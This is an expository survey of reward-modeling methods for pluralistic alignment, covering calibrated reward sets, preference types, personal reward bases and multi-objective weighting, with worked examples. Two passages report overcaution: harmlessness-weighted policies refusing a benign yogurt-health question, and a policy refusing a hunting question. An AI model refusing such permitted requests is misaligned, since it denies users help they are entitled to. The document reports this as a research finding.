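In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of weighted rewards whose preferences split in the same proportions as the population's, without trying to identify types of people. If 70 percent of people prefer one response to another, rewards with 70 percent of the total weight should also score it higher. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between the share of people and the share of weight, both written as fractions, averages at most ε over pairs of responses.

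A small set of rewards can approximate the split in a population of any size. If we draw k people at random and copy their rewards, the expected squared difference between their split and the population's on any pair is at most 1/(4k). With 25 rewards, this bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of rewards proportional to 1/ε is always enough.

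Finding a good set is harder than proving that one exists, because developers can't copy people's rewards. Even for a single prompt, finding a perfect match is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The researchers therefore build the set one reward at a time. They train the first reward on the share of annotators who preferred each response. For each later reward, they measure the current set's error on each pair, train the new reward to correct it, and readjust all the weights.

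This requires several judgments of each pair, though not the annotators' identities, and many datasets keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues used three datasets with human annotators and one with AI reward models as annotators. On new prompts, two to four rewards matched the splits better than any single reward could, and the gains tapered off at around six rewards.

That comparison puts the single reward at a disadvantage, because it treats the reward as predicting that everyone prefers the higher-scoring response. On a pair that splits 63 to 37, that prediction is off by at least 37 points. A Bradley–Terry reward can express a 63–37 split by scoring the two responses close together, so developers don't need several rewards just to predict votes. Several rewards are useful because each ranks responses in its own consistent way, and developers can train a separate policy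 on each. They can then show a user answers from all the policies, let the user choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights, which gives a form of proportional representation.

A set of rewards that represents the whole population might include one for an extreme view. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove rewards that disagree with people unusually often without making the set match the population too much worse. But this guarantee is useful only where people mostly agree. In one of their datasets, an average of 37 percent of annotators opposed the majority. With that much disagreement and a typical error of 10 points in the match, the theorem's threshold is so high that no reward would qualify for removal.

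### Few enough to test

The practical case for a few types is strongest where every policy needs expensive checks. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of powered leg exoskeletons, whose medical versions need software validation, a risk analysis and a clinical evaluation in the United States. A manufacturer could hardly repeat all this for each wearer's own policy, but a single policy would ignore differences in how people want to move. With PREC, the method the paper proposes, the manufacturer decides how many policies it can afford to validate and learns that number of types.

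PREC first learns a general representation of movement from all users' recorded movements. This step uses no preference labels, so mistakes in the labels can't affect it. Users then mark short clips as good or bad, and PREC sorts the users into types in much the same way as MaxMin-RLHF. With this kind of sorting, a type may briefly have only two or three members, and its reward then fits the mistakes in their labels. PREC prevents this by letting each user's labels leak slightly into the other types' rewards. With a leak of 0.1, for example, a user's labels count fully toward their own type's reward and one-tenth as much toward each of the others.

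In simulations of four simple walking and running robots, with few and noisy labels from each simulated user, PREC's policies did better on three measures of overall welfare than either one shared policy or separate policies for each user. The advantage over separate policies depends on labels being scarce. Users who provide plenty of labels have less to gain from pooling them, though the savings on validation would remain.

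### How many types are there?

Critics of mixtures object that the data may not determine how many types to use. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if the assumed shape of the clusters is even slightly wrong, a standard Bayesian analysis adds clusters without limit as data accumulates. The extra clusters make up for the imperfect fit. Real choices surely depart a little from the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer with more data would keep finding more types. If people's tastes vary continuously, there is no true number to find, as *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) cautions about clusters in general.

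Supporters can reply that the number of types is a design decision. Kim and colleagues set it by the testing budget. Chidambaram and colleagues tried several numbers on separate validation data and settled on four for both of their datasets, although they had built one dataset from three personalities. Choosing too many types seems to do little harm. Shen and colleagues found that too few rewards hurt accuracy, while spare ones received little weight, and developers could merge those that made nearly the same predictions. The main drawback of extra rewards was that the router needed more labeled examples to choose among them.

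### Are the types real?

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from data in which researchers created the types themselves. MaxMin-RLHF used GPT-4 to simulate two kinds of annotators, and Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users from four countries and three personalities. Such experiments show that the methods can often find clusters that exist, but not that real people form clusters.

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) clustered 21 real annotators, who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, into two types. A single reward predicted 52.1 percent of choices, and the two separate rewards predicted 53.2 and 52.7 percent. All three figures are so close to chance that the models had learned very little about anyone's preferences, so the result is weak evidence for or against separate rewards.

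A cluster can also reflect how people answer instead of what they want. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute some of the inconsistent ratings in PRISM to confusion about the task. If several annotators misread the rating scale in the same way, a clustering method could group them together and learn a reward from their mistake. Pooling wouldn't help, because it averages out only independent mistakes. A developer could check for this by splitting each annotator's comparisons in half, clustering each half separately, and seeing whether the same people are grouped together both times. However, a misunderstanding that annotators share consistently could still pass this test.

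Chidambaram and colleagues concede that preferences probably lie on a continuum, but defend types as a useful approximation that economists and psychologists also use. Halpern and colleagues, in their work on pairwise calibration, go further and accept that their rewards may not correspond to any actual groups. Accepting this is reasonable if the aim is to offer users a variety of policies. The mismatch is a more serious problem for a developer who wants to protect the worst-off group, because raising the reward of an artificial type may not help any real person.

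### People who fit no type

In the worked example, 30 comparisons were enough to place the annotator in type 1 with near-certainty. Yet the type 1 model predicted her choices only moderately well, giving a probability of just 0.4 to one choice in three. The calculation compares how well the types fit her, so it can assign nearly all the probability to one type even when neither fits well. Someone whose tastes lie halfway between two types may therefore get a policy designed for one of them. A developer can look for such people by checking how well their assigned reward predicts new choices, and can give them the shared reward if it predicts those choices better.

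There may be too few people with a rare taste to train a reward for them. Mukherjee and colleagues address this by building each type's reward from traits that all types share, so that everyone's comparisons help to learn the traits and only the mix is specific to the type. In another film-review experiment, with a minority of 1 percent, this raised the minority's average score from 0.59 under MaxMin-RLHF to 0.69. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81. In an experiment with math problems, sharing traits did much better for minorities of up to 10 percent, but fully separate rewards did better once the minority reached 15 percent.

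Shared traits also help when people's preferences vary independently. Suppose people differ on five yes-or-no preferences, such as whether they like short answers, formal language or plenty of examples. These can combine in 32 ways, so a mixture would need 32 types to represent everyone. Five shared rewards could also represent everyone if each person had their own weight for each reward.

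## The case for a reward for each person, built from shared parts

Supporters of personal rewards think that people rarely fall into distinct types and instead differ by degree, along a small number of shared directions such as length, formality and warmth. One reader wants slightly more detail than another, and a third wants the same amount of detail in a warmer tone. If so, developers can learn the directions from everyone's comparisons, and need only a few choices from each person to learn where that person stands.

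In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which 51 percent of users prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer another. A model that always gives the more popular answer disappoints 49 percent of users every time, while one that picks between the answers in those proportions disappoints everybody about half the time.

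A model can match users' choices more often if its response depends on who is asking. Suppose half of the users would choose response A over response B 90 percent of the time, and the other half would choose it 20 percent of the time. Giving everyone A matches a user's choice 55 percent of the time. Giving A to the first half and B to the second matches it 85 percent of the time.

### A weighted sum of shared rewards

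Person i's reward is usually a weighted sum of the functions φ₁ to φ_K in the shared reward basis:

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_iK φ_K(x, y)

The user weights w_i1 to w_iK belong to that person alone.

For example, one shared function might score detail and another might score warmth. Response A scores 4 for detail and 1 for warmth, and response B scores 1 for detail and 3 for warmth. The Bradley–Terry model gives the chances in the last column.

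| User | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 88% |
| Lena | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 62% |
| Tom | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 27% |

Maya and Tom rank the two responses in opposite orders, although they would agree that A is more detailed and B is warmer. Lena's preferences are between theirs, and a weighted sum gives her a reward that reflects this. A mixture with one type like Maya and one like Tom would have no reward that fits her. A mixture is a special case of the weighted sum in which each user puts all their weight on one function.

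Only the last step is a simple sum, so the shared functions can be as complicated as any other reward model. Developers usually build them by giving a language model K outputs instead of one.

### From film ratings to responses

The idea comes from recommender systems. Collaborative filtering uses the ratings of customers with similar tastes to predict which films a customer will like. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds on a version that uses comparisons instead of ratings.

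A table of the reward each user gets from each film has a row for each user and a column for each film. With 1,000 users and 10,000 films, the table has 10 million cells, and each user's choices reveal only a few of them. But if each user's reward is a weighted sum of five shared functions, the whole table can be calculated from five weights for each user and five scores for each film, or 55,000 numbers in all. Other people's choices help to estimate the scores of films that a user has never seen.

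A table can list every film in a service's catalog, but it can't list every response a language model could write. Bose and colleagues therefore replace the table's columns with a function that calculates any response's scores from its text. Their method, also called LoRe, uses an existing reward model to turn each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, then learns K weighted sums of those numbers. With five weighted sums and 1,000 users, LoRe trains only about 25,000 numbers.

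The developer learns the shared functions and the annotators' weights together by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. This requires a record of which choices came from the same person, though the record can use a code instead of a name. When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the functions and fits only that user's weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no inferior local optima. In simulations, a few dozen comparisons or fewer can be enough.

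Barreto and colleagues note that three groups proposed this design at about the same time. The third group, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, call their version PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025). The three versions differ mainly in which weights they allow and how they learn the shared functions.

### Why the sign of a weight matters

LoRe requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to one. PReF and the DeepMind method allow any weights, including negative ones.

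LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. If the only shared function gives longer responses higher scores, every user has a weight of exactly 1 and gets the same reward. If the developer drops the requirement that weights add up to one but still forbids negative weights, one user can have a weight of 0.5 and another a weight of 3, so the second chooses longer responses more consistently. But neither can prefer shorter ones, because multiplying scores by a positive number never reverses their order. PReF allows negative weights, so it can represent someone who prefers shorter responses with a weight of −1.

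LoRe needs a second function to represent different preferences about length. If the first function is length and the second is its negative, a user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 has a reward of 0.8 times length. Swapping the weights gives −0.8 times length, and weights of 0.5 and 0.5 make the user indifferent to length.

In general, if people's weights have some size limit, d + 1 functions with LoRe's weights can represent everything that d functions with otherwise unrestricted weights can. Similarly, a large enough triangle can enclose any bounded region of a plane. So LoRe can represent opposite tastes if the developer allows enough functions and training finds the right ones.

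LoRe's restriction to non-negative weights can also be useful. If every shared function scores response A above response B, LoRe ranks A above B for every possible user. A developer who made sure every function penalized dangerous instructions would know that no user's weights could turn that penalty into a reward. If negative weights were allowed, a user's weights could turn a preference for accuracy into a preference for error. But if all the annotators liked a quality that a new user dislikes, LoRe may have no way to represent that user.

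### Learning the shared functions

Learning the functions and the weights together is harder than fitting weights to known functions. The reward depends on their product, so the best choice of each depends on the other, and training can settle on a poor combination. Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied widely between runs.

PReF reduces this problem by starting from a table of recorded choices, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks the table into patterns, ordered by how much of the table they reproduce. For example, if some users always choose the longer response and others always choose the shorter one, their rows are opposites. A single pattern then reproduces both, with a positive number for the first group and a negative number for the second. PReF uses the first few patterns as a starting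 point, then adjusts the functions and the weights to fit the recorded choices, with a penalty on large weights.

Even a perfect fit doesn't determine what each function measures, so a learned function may not match any quality that people have a name for. Suppose a developer replaces detail and warmth with two new functions, their sum and their difference. Maya's weights change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.3, but all her rewards stay the same. Still, when Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the main directions they had learned from simulated users, some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal," resembled the traits they had given those users.

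PReF also needs several people to judge the same pairs of responses, and few datasets have this. PRISM has real judgments from about 1,500 people, but they didn't judge the same responses, so the researchers used a language model to simulate 50 users' preferences for each prompt. On this data, using more than six shared functions brought little improvement. This is consistent with tastes varying in only a few ways, but simulated users may vary in fewer ways than real people do.

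The DeepMind researchers tested a much more varied population of simulated users. Every user either liked or disliked each of 13 features of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 combinations. With 32 learned functions, the method's accuracy for new users hardly fell as their tastes became more diverse, while a single reward became much less accurate. The method worked best with more functions than there were real features, so a developer can't assume that each learned function corresponds to one feature. But too many functions would defeat the purpose of sharing them, because with as many functions as annotators, each annotator could have a separate reward.

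Barreto and colleagues also tried training an ordinary single reward on everyone's choices, then refitting its last layer to ten comparisons from each new user. This predicted users' choices no better than the single reward did. They conclude that a model trained without data on who made each choice doesn't learn the features on which people differ. The difficulty of fitting a whole layer to ten comparisons may also explain the result. LoRe also starts from an ordinary reward model, but it uses data that records who made each choice to learn how to combine that model's features.

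### Ideal points

Some qualities are best in moderation. A reader who likes answers of about 200 words dislikes both 50 words and 1,000. A weight on length can't express this, because it always favors either the longest response or the shortest.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, in which each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. If a response's length is L and the user's ideal length is a, both in hundreds of words, the reward is −(L − a)². For a user whose ideal length is 2, responses with lengths of 1, 2.5 and 4 have rewards of −1, −0.25 and −4, so the user prefers the response with a length of 2.5.

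PAL does this in a learned space with many dimensions. A neural network places each response in the space, and each user's ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototype points that all users share. The weights follow the same rule as in LoRe. PAL can represent users with opposite tastes if prototypes lie on opposite sides of the space.

Ideal points look quite different from weighted sums, but multiplying out the square shows that they are closely related:

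−(L − a)² = −L² + 2aL − a²

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when the user compares two of them. This leaves a weighted sum of two shared functions, −L² with a weight of 1 for everybody and L with a weight of 2a. The same algebra works in any number of dimensions. But in practice, PAL averages the prototypes before passing the result through the neural network, so fitting a new user's weights is no longer simple logistic regression.

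In Chen and colleagues' second version, what a user looks for depends on the prompt. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is exactly a weighted sum of shared rewards.

### Inferring a hidden vector

Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024. It uses an encoder, a neural network that summarizes a user's past choices as a hidden vector, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. The reward model takes this vector as input along with the prompt and response, and it can learn to combine them in ways other than a weighted sum. The encoder can compute a new user's vector from their choices immediately, without any fitting.

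The encoder produces a range of plausible vectors rather than just one. The reward model is trained on vectors drawn from this range, so it learns to give sensible rewards for users whose vectors it wasn't trained on.

VPL's weakness is that it never refits anything to the individual. Bose and colleagues found that users' hidden vectors barely changed as more of their choices became available. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a similar pattern with simulated users. When the number of choices from each user increased from five to 20, the rate at which personalized responses beat the original model's rose from 78 to 80 percent with VPL and from 77 to 85 percent with PReF.

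### Starting closer to a new user

Several methods from 2026 are designed to learn more from a user's first few choices. Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), keeps the weighted sum but also learns the best weights to start from. It fits a new user with only a few small adjustments, so the starting weights matter.

Suppose a new user's first choice is the warmer response B over the more detailed response A. With starting weights of 0.5 on detail and 0.5 on warmth, the model gives that choice a probability of 38 percent. One adjustment with a step size of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.31 and 0.62, which raises the probability to 58 percent. If the model started from Maya's weights instead, one adjustment with the same step size would raise the probability only from 12 to 30 percent.

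To find good starting weights, the developer splits each annotator's comparisons into two sets. For each annotator, the developer adjusts the shared starting weights using the first set and tests the adjusted weights on the second. The developer then changes the starting weights and the shared functions to improve the test results across all annotators.

Cai and colleagues give extra weight to annotators whose choices the adjusted model still predicts badly. Otherwise, training would mostly serve people with common tastes. But annotators can be hard to predict because they answer carelessly, and giving them extra weight would train the model on their mistakes.

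### Allowing for uncertainty

A person's preferences are harder to estimate from three choices than from 30, but in either case LoRe and PReF give the user a single set of weights with no indication of how reliable it is. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user as a probability distribution over positions in a learned space, which is narrower when the user's position is more certain.

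An encoder turns each of the user's choices into an estimate of their position, with a variance that shows how uncertain the estimate is. The method then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. For example, if one choice gives a position of 0 with a variance of 1, and another gives 3 with a variance of 0.5, the second estimate counts twice as much. The combined position is 2, and its variance falls to 0.33.

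Each shared reward function also has a cloud in the same space, and the user's weights depend on how close their cloud is to each function's cloud. The weights are positive and add up to one, as in LoRe, but a new user needs no separate fitting because the encoder produces their cloud in one pass, as in VPL. In tests on real users, Lee and colleagues' method was more accurate than the alternatives, including LoRe, which performed worse than Bose and colleagues had reported.

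The method also makes more cautious predictions when the shared functions disagree. Suppose a user weighs two functions equally, and response A scores 3 points higher than B on one and 1 point lower on the other. A's average lead is 1, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts that the user will choose A 73 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues' correction lowers this to 65 percent. Caution makes sense if the equal weights come from a lack of data. But someone who really cares equally about both qualities gets the same cautious prediction, because the correction depends on the weights and the disagreement between functions.

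### Reading preferences from examples and response times

Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in their input, without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses this ability to predict a new person's choices from a list of their earlier ones.

A simple one-layer version can provably go wrong even with unlimited examples. It averages the differences in features between chosen and rejected responses, then applies a fixed linear formula to estimate the person's weights. But the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger, and no linear formula can undo this for every person.

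The researchers describe this as a limitation of choice data, but their proof covers only the simple model. With known features and unlimited choices, ordinary logistic regression would recover the weights.

To fix this, they record how long people take to decide. They assume that a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences lead to quick decisions. In this model, if choosing the first response counts as +1 and choosing the second as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is exactly twice the reward difference. The ratio is therefore 2 for a difference of 1 and 8 for a difference of 4, and it doesn't flatten as the difference grows.

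In one experiment, the small language model GPT-2 learned from people's choices between pairs of foods. After seeing 16 choices from people unlike those in its training data, it correctly predicted 63 percent of their other choices without response times and 71 percent with them. Chatbot responses are a harder case because the time someone takes to compare two long answers depends on how fast they read. The theory also averages choices and times over several people with the same reward, which is hard to do if everyone's reward is different.

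### Criteria written in words

A user's preferences can change with the situation. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. User weights, like fixed types, stay the same in every situation, although the shared functions can take the prompt into account.

P-GenRM, from researchers at Alibaba, replaces the weights with text. A language model shared by all users reads some of a user's past choices and any preferences they have stated. It then writes a short description of what the user probably wants from the current request, lists weighted criteria, and scores the responses against them.

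Training starts with examples of good evaluations. The next stage uses recorded choices and rewards the model for scoring the chosen response higher and for writing criteria that cover the user's stated preferences. A final stage adds more of the difficult cases.

A single description may be wrong, so P-GenRM writes several and averages the resulting scores. It also scores the response as several similar users might, and adds the average of those scores. This extra step improved results by about 3 percent. But the similar users together count as much as the user does, so the scores for someone with unusual tastes can shift toward what similar users prefer.

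In *P-Check*, Seo and Lee also put the criteria into words by training a separate model to write a checklist that guides the reward. Items that best distinguish the responses a user prefers from the ones they reject get more weight.

Users can read and correct a written criterion, which they can't do with a weight of 0.3 on an unnamed function. But a criterion may sound right without determining the score, so a developer would still need to test whether changing it changes the score as expected.

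### From a personal reward to a response

A personal reward changes what a user reads only once the developer uses it to produce responses. The most direct way to do this is to retrain the language model on each user's reward, but that would take a separate training run for every user.

With a weighted sum, the developer can instead train one policy for each shared function and combine the policies for each user. Recall that the best policy for a reward r multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(r/β). If a user's weights add up to one, as in LoRe, their best policy is therefore

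π_i(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^(w_i1) × … × π_K(y | x)^(w_iK)

where π₁ to π_K are the best policies for the shared functions.

Suppose that responses A and B from the earlier example start out equally likely and that β = 2. The policy for detail then writes A 82 percent of the time, and the policy for warmth writes it 27 percent of the time. Combining the two policies with Maya's weights gives A 73 percent of the time, and combining them with Tom's gives A 38 percent. Ideally, separate training runs for Maya and Tom would produce exactly these combined policies. Bose and colleagues show that developers can learn the shared policies directly from comparisons, as DPO does for a single policy. However, the formula applies to whole responses, and language models write a small piece of text at a time, so combining the policies at each step is an approximation.

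A simpler option is to have an unmodified model write several responses and show the user the one with the highest personal reward. Barreto and colleagues tried this with up to 40 responses per prompt. Simulated users preferred the response their personal reward selected to the one a single reward selected, and the advantage grew with the number of responses. This method works with any language model, but it can't help a user who wants a short answer if all 40 are long. *REAR* (2026) describes a variant that separately scores how well each response answers the question and how well it respects the user's stated preference.

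The developer can also guide the model as it writes by raising the probability of continuations that seem likely to lead to a higher personal reward. This can produce responses that the original model would rarely write, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and a way to predict the reward of an unfinished response.

Users could also tell the model what they want. Shenfeld and colleagues compared guided generation with instructions that PRISM participants had written for a chatbot. A language model acting as each participant preferred responses based on these instructions to ordinary ones 62 percent of the time. It preferred guided responses to ordinary ones 77 percent of the time, after only five comparisons from each simulated participant. People may not know how to describe their preferences, or may leave out something important. But the same kind of simulation supplied the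 comparisons and judged the results, which gave the learned rewards an advantage over instructions written by real people.

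## The case for scoring named value dimensions separately

A reward built from learned functions can predict what someone will choose without showing why. A fourth approach names the parts of the reward from the start. The developer lists value dimensions, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, trains a separate score for each, and then decides how much each should count.

Separate scores make trade-offs visible. If training makes a model safer but less useful, one score rises and the other falls, while a single combined score might barely move. Users and institutions can also set the weight of each score directly, without comparing any responses. For example, a user can ask for shorter answers, or a hospital can insist on caution.

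Named scores also help auditors see why one response beat another. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reward that comes 40 percent from helpfulness and 60 percent from length. Suppose response A leads response B by 2 points under such a reward. A single score would show the auditor only that lead, while named scores would show that 0.8 points came from helpfulness and 1.2 from length. The developer could then set the weight on length to zero, and A would still win by 0.8.

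Scoring value dimensions separately works best when people agree about how helpful or brief a response is and disagree only about how much each quality matters. Rating data gives some idea of how often this is the case.

### From ratings to a combined score

The developer first needs ratings on each dimension. *HelpSteer* (2023), an early open dataset, has about 37,000 samples. About 200 annotators in the United States rated them for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. About 1,000 annotators worked on its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), which took much more effort per sample.

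Wang and colleagues point out that a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 produces the same comparison as a pair rated 2 and 3. Ratings can therefore show how strongly someone prefers a response, which win rates alone can't. But one person's 4 may be another's 3, and the inconsistent scores in PRISM show that even one person's ratings can drift.

Annotators also agree more on some dimensions than on others. In HelpSteer2, agreement was initially 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.169 for coherence, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The developers clarified the instructions and later dropped the roughly 10 percent of samples whose helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points on a five-point scale. Dropping them makes sense if the differences were mistakes, but if annotators had different ideas of helpfulness, the filter removed disagreement that a model of many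 preferences should learn.

The next step is to train a reward model with one output per dimension. Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM, which has 19 outputs based on ratings from eight datasets. They froze an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted a linear layer on top to minimize the squared difference between the predicted and recorded ratings.

Finally, the developer combines the outputs into one reward with a weighted sum, as for personal rewards. ArmoRM uses a small network, trained on ordinary comparisons, to set the weights for each prompt, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a math problem. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built on. Some of the improvement may come from the additional data. ArmoRM gives every user the same weights for the same prompt,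 so it is still a shared reward, though a developer could replace its weights with a user's own.

### What the scores reveal and what they hide

Separate scores can show whether two aims conflict. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) scored pairs of responses from a model that hadn't been trained for either aim. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores agreed on the better response in only 26 percent of pairs, so improving one usually worsens the other. For summaries, scores for overall quality and faithfulness to the original agreed 44 percent of the time, which is close to the 50 percent expected of unrelated scores, so a developer has little to trade off.

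Conflicting aims can also interfere with each other inside a reward model. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both. The models trained for both often did worse than those trained for one. They also found neurons that promoted one aim and often suppressed the other. These results support training a separate score for each aim, but they don't show how to weigh the scores.

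Some of the conflict between dimensions comes from the prompt. No answer to a request for a poison recipe is both helpful and harmless, but an answer to a question about storing chemicals safely can be both. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) proposes finding training prompts that allow high scores on only one dimension and rewriting them to call for several. The method raised the average reward by 4.6 percent when the model trained on all the dimensions together.

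A score may not measure what its name suggests. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, policies that gave harmlessness a high weight refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness score used in training rewarded such refusals, while a second harmlessness score, held out for testing, penalized them. Their humor score came from a classifier that favored brief, casual replies, so a user who asked for more humor might just get shorter answers.

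Named outputs don't make the rest of the model easier to understand either. *reward-lens* (2026) examines where in a network's 32 layers a preference between two responses forms. In a single-score model, it consistently formed about 90 percent of the way through. In ArmoRM, it formed earlier on average, but the location varied much more between pairs of responses. An auditor therefore has to test each score on examples, including questions that mention nothing dangerous.

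### Serving many weightings

To avoid a separate training run for every weighting, researchers have combined already trained models, steered a model while it writes, and trained one model to follow any weighting.

Rewarded soups (2023) trains one policy per dimension and averages their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a user who weighs harmlessness at 0.8 and helpfulness at 0.2, each parameter of the new model is 0.8 times its value in the harmlessness policy plus 0.2 times its value in the helpfulness policy. This produces a single model of the usual size. However, the policies must share an architecture and a starting point, and parameters halfway between two models may not produce behavior halfway between them. Bone Soups (2025) averages policies that were each trained on a mixture of dimensions, such as 70 percent helpfulness and 30 percent harmlessness. This usually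 gave better trade-offs in Lee and colleagues' tests, but some mixtures reduced the range of trade-offs to almost nothing.

Multi-objective DPO, or MODPO, which Zhou and colleagues developed at about the same time as rewarded soups, avoids reinforcement learning. Suppose the developer has comparisons for helpfulness and a harmlessness score. The best policy for weights w₁ and w₂ satisfies, apart from a term that cancels in comparisons,

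w₁ r_help + w₂ r_harmless = β log(π / π_ref)

Solving for r_help gives (β log(π / π_ref) − w₂ r_harmless) / w₁. MODPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the policy to the helpfulness comparisons. The harmlessness score can be reused, but each weighting still requires its own policy.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, combine finished policies with the formula that gave Maya and Tom their personal policies. The researchers add a way to choose weights when nobody has specified any. They define

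Z(x) = the sum over responses y of π₁(y | x)^(w₁) × … × π_K(y | x)^(w_K)

and choose the weights that minimize the average of log Z over prompts. They prove that the resulting policy maximizes the reward on the worst-served dimension, after putting the rewards on a common scale and including the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model.

The earlier policies for detail and warmth wrote response A 82 and 27 percent of the time, respectively. Z is 1 when either policy has all the weight. Z is lowest, at about 0.83, when the weight on detail is 0.49, and the combined policy then writes A 56 percent of the time.

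In a test with helpfulness, harmlessness and humor at β = 0.5, MPO's lowest win rate against the starting model was 53.1 percent, compared with 50.0 for rewarded soups with equal weights and 46.1 for MaxMin-RLHF. At β = 0.1, all three methods lost to the starting model on helpfulness, with MPO winning 46.3 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the responses, so the results depend on how those models rate helpfulness and humor. MPO also requires keeping several policies in memory.

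*PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts its choices as it writes. At each step, the model generates a set of likely next words or word pieces. A separate reward model scores each candidate on several features, weights the scores by the user's preferences, and raises or lowers the candidate's probability. If two candidates start with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and the adjustment favors the second by a factor of 2.7, the second's probability rises to 64 percent. One reward model can serve many users, including some whose preferences weren't in the training data, but every response takes extra computation.

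*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) extends this kind of steering with a method that offered a wider range of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than three earlier methods. Its responses also scored 14.6 percent higher on the requested weightings than those of GenARM, which adds up the outputs of separate reward models.

Several recent methods train one policy to read the weights from its input. *One Model for All* (2026) and Lee and colleagues' MAESTRO both do this in a single training run. A MAESTRO prompt might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, MAESTRO measures which weightings the policy performs worst on and trains it on those more often. When someone asked which animals they could hunt for fun, the policy listed some with all the weight on helpfulness. With equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting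 a license. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

Lee and colleagues compared the cost of covering 11 weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Method | What the developer trains | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 11 policies, one per weighting | 101.9 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 policies, then averages them | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 2 policies on mixed aims, then averages them | at least 18.8 |
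| MAESTRO | 1 policy that reads the weights | 9.0 |

MAESTRO also had a higher weighted reward on its worst weighting (0.76) than the averaging methods had on theirs (0.41 for Bone Soups and 0.29 for rewarded soups). Putting the weights in the prompt without this training barely changed the responses. But the experiments used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and newer models may follow such instructions with less training or none.

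### When no weighting selects the balanced response

All these methods aim at a weighted sum, which can't express every preference. Suppose someone asks how to repot a plant, and the model can write three responses:

| Response | Detail | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Full guide | 10 | 0 |
| One-line tip | 0 | 10 |
| Short paragraph | 4 | 4 |

No weighting of detail and brevity selects the short paragraph, although many people would want it and neither of the other responses beats it on both dimensions. With a weight of w on detail and 1 − w on brevity, the guide scores 10w, the tip scores 10(1 − w), and the paragraph always scores 4. For any w, either the guide or the tip scores at least 5. If the paragraph scored 6 on both dimensions, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

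The three responses lie on the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one dimension without being worse on another. On a graph of detail against brevity, the weights set the slope of a straight line, and the highest-scoring option is the last one the line touches as it slides outward. The paragraph lies inside the line joining the other two responses, so one of them always scores higher, whatever the weights. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this geometric argument to explain why fixed weights miss parts of the front.

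Lee and colleagues note that weighted sums can reach the whole front when policies can be mixed. For example, a policy that writes the guide half the time and the tip half the time averages 5 on each dimension, which beats the paragraph's 4. Mixing improves the average, but a person who wants a short paragraph won't be satisfied by a long guide one time and a one-line tip the next.

The penalty for diverging from the starting model reduces the problem. With equal weights, β = 2 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy writes the paragraph 23 percent of the time. At β = 0.2, it does so only 0.3 percent of the time.

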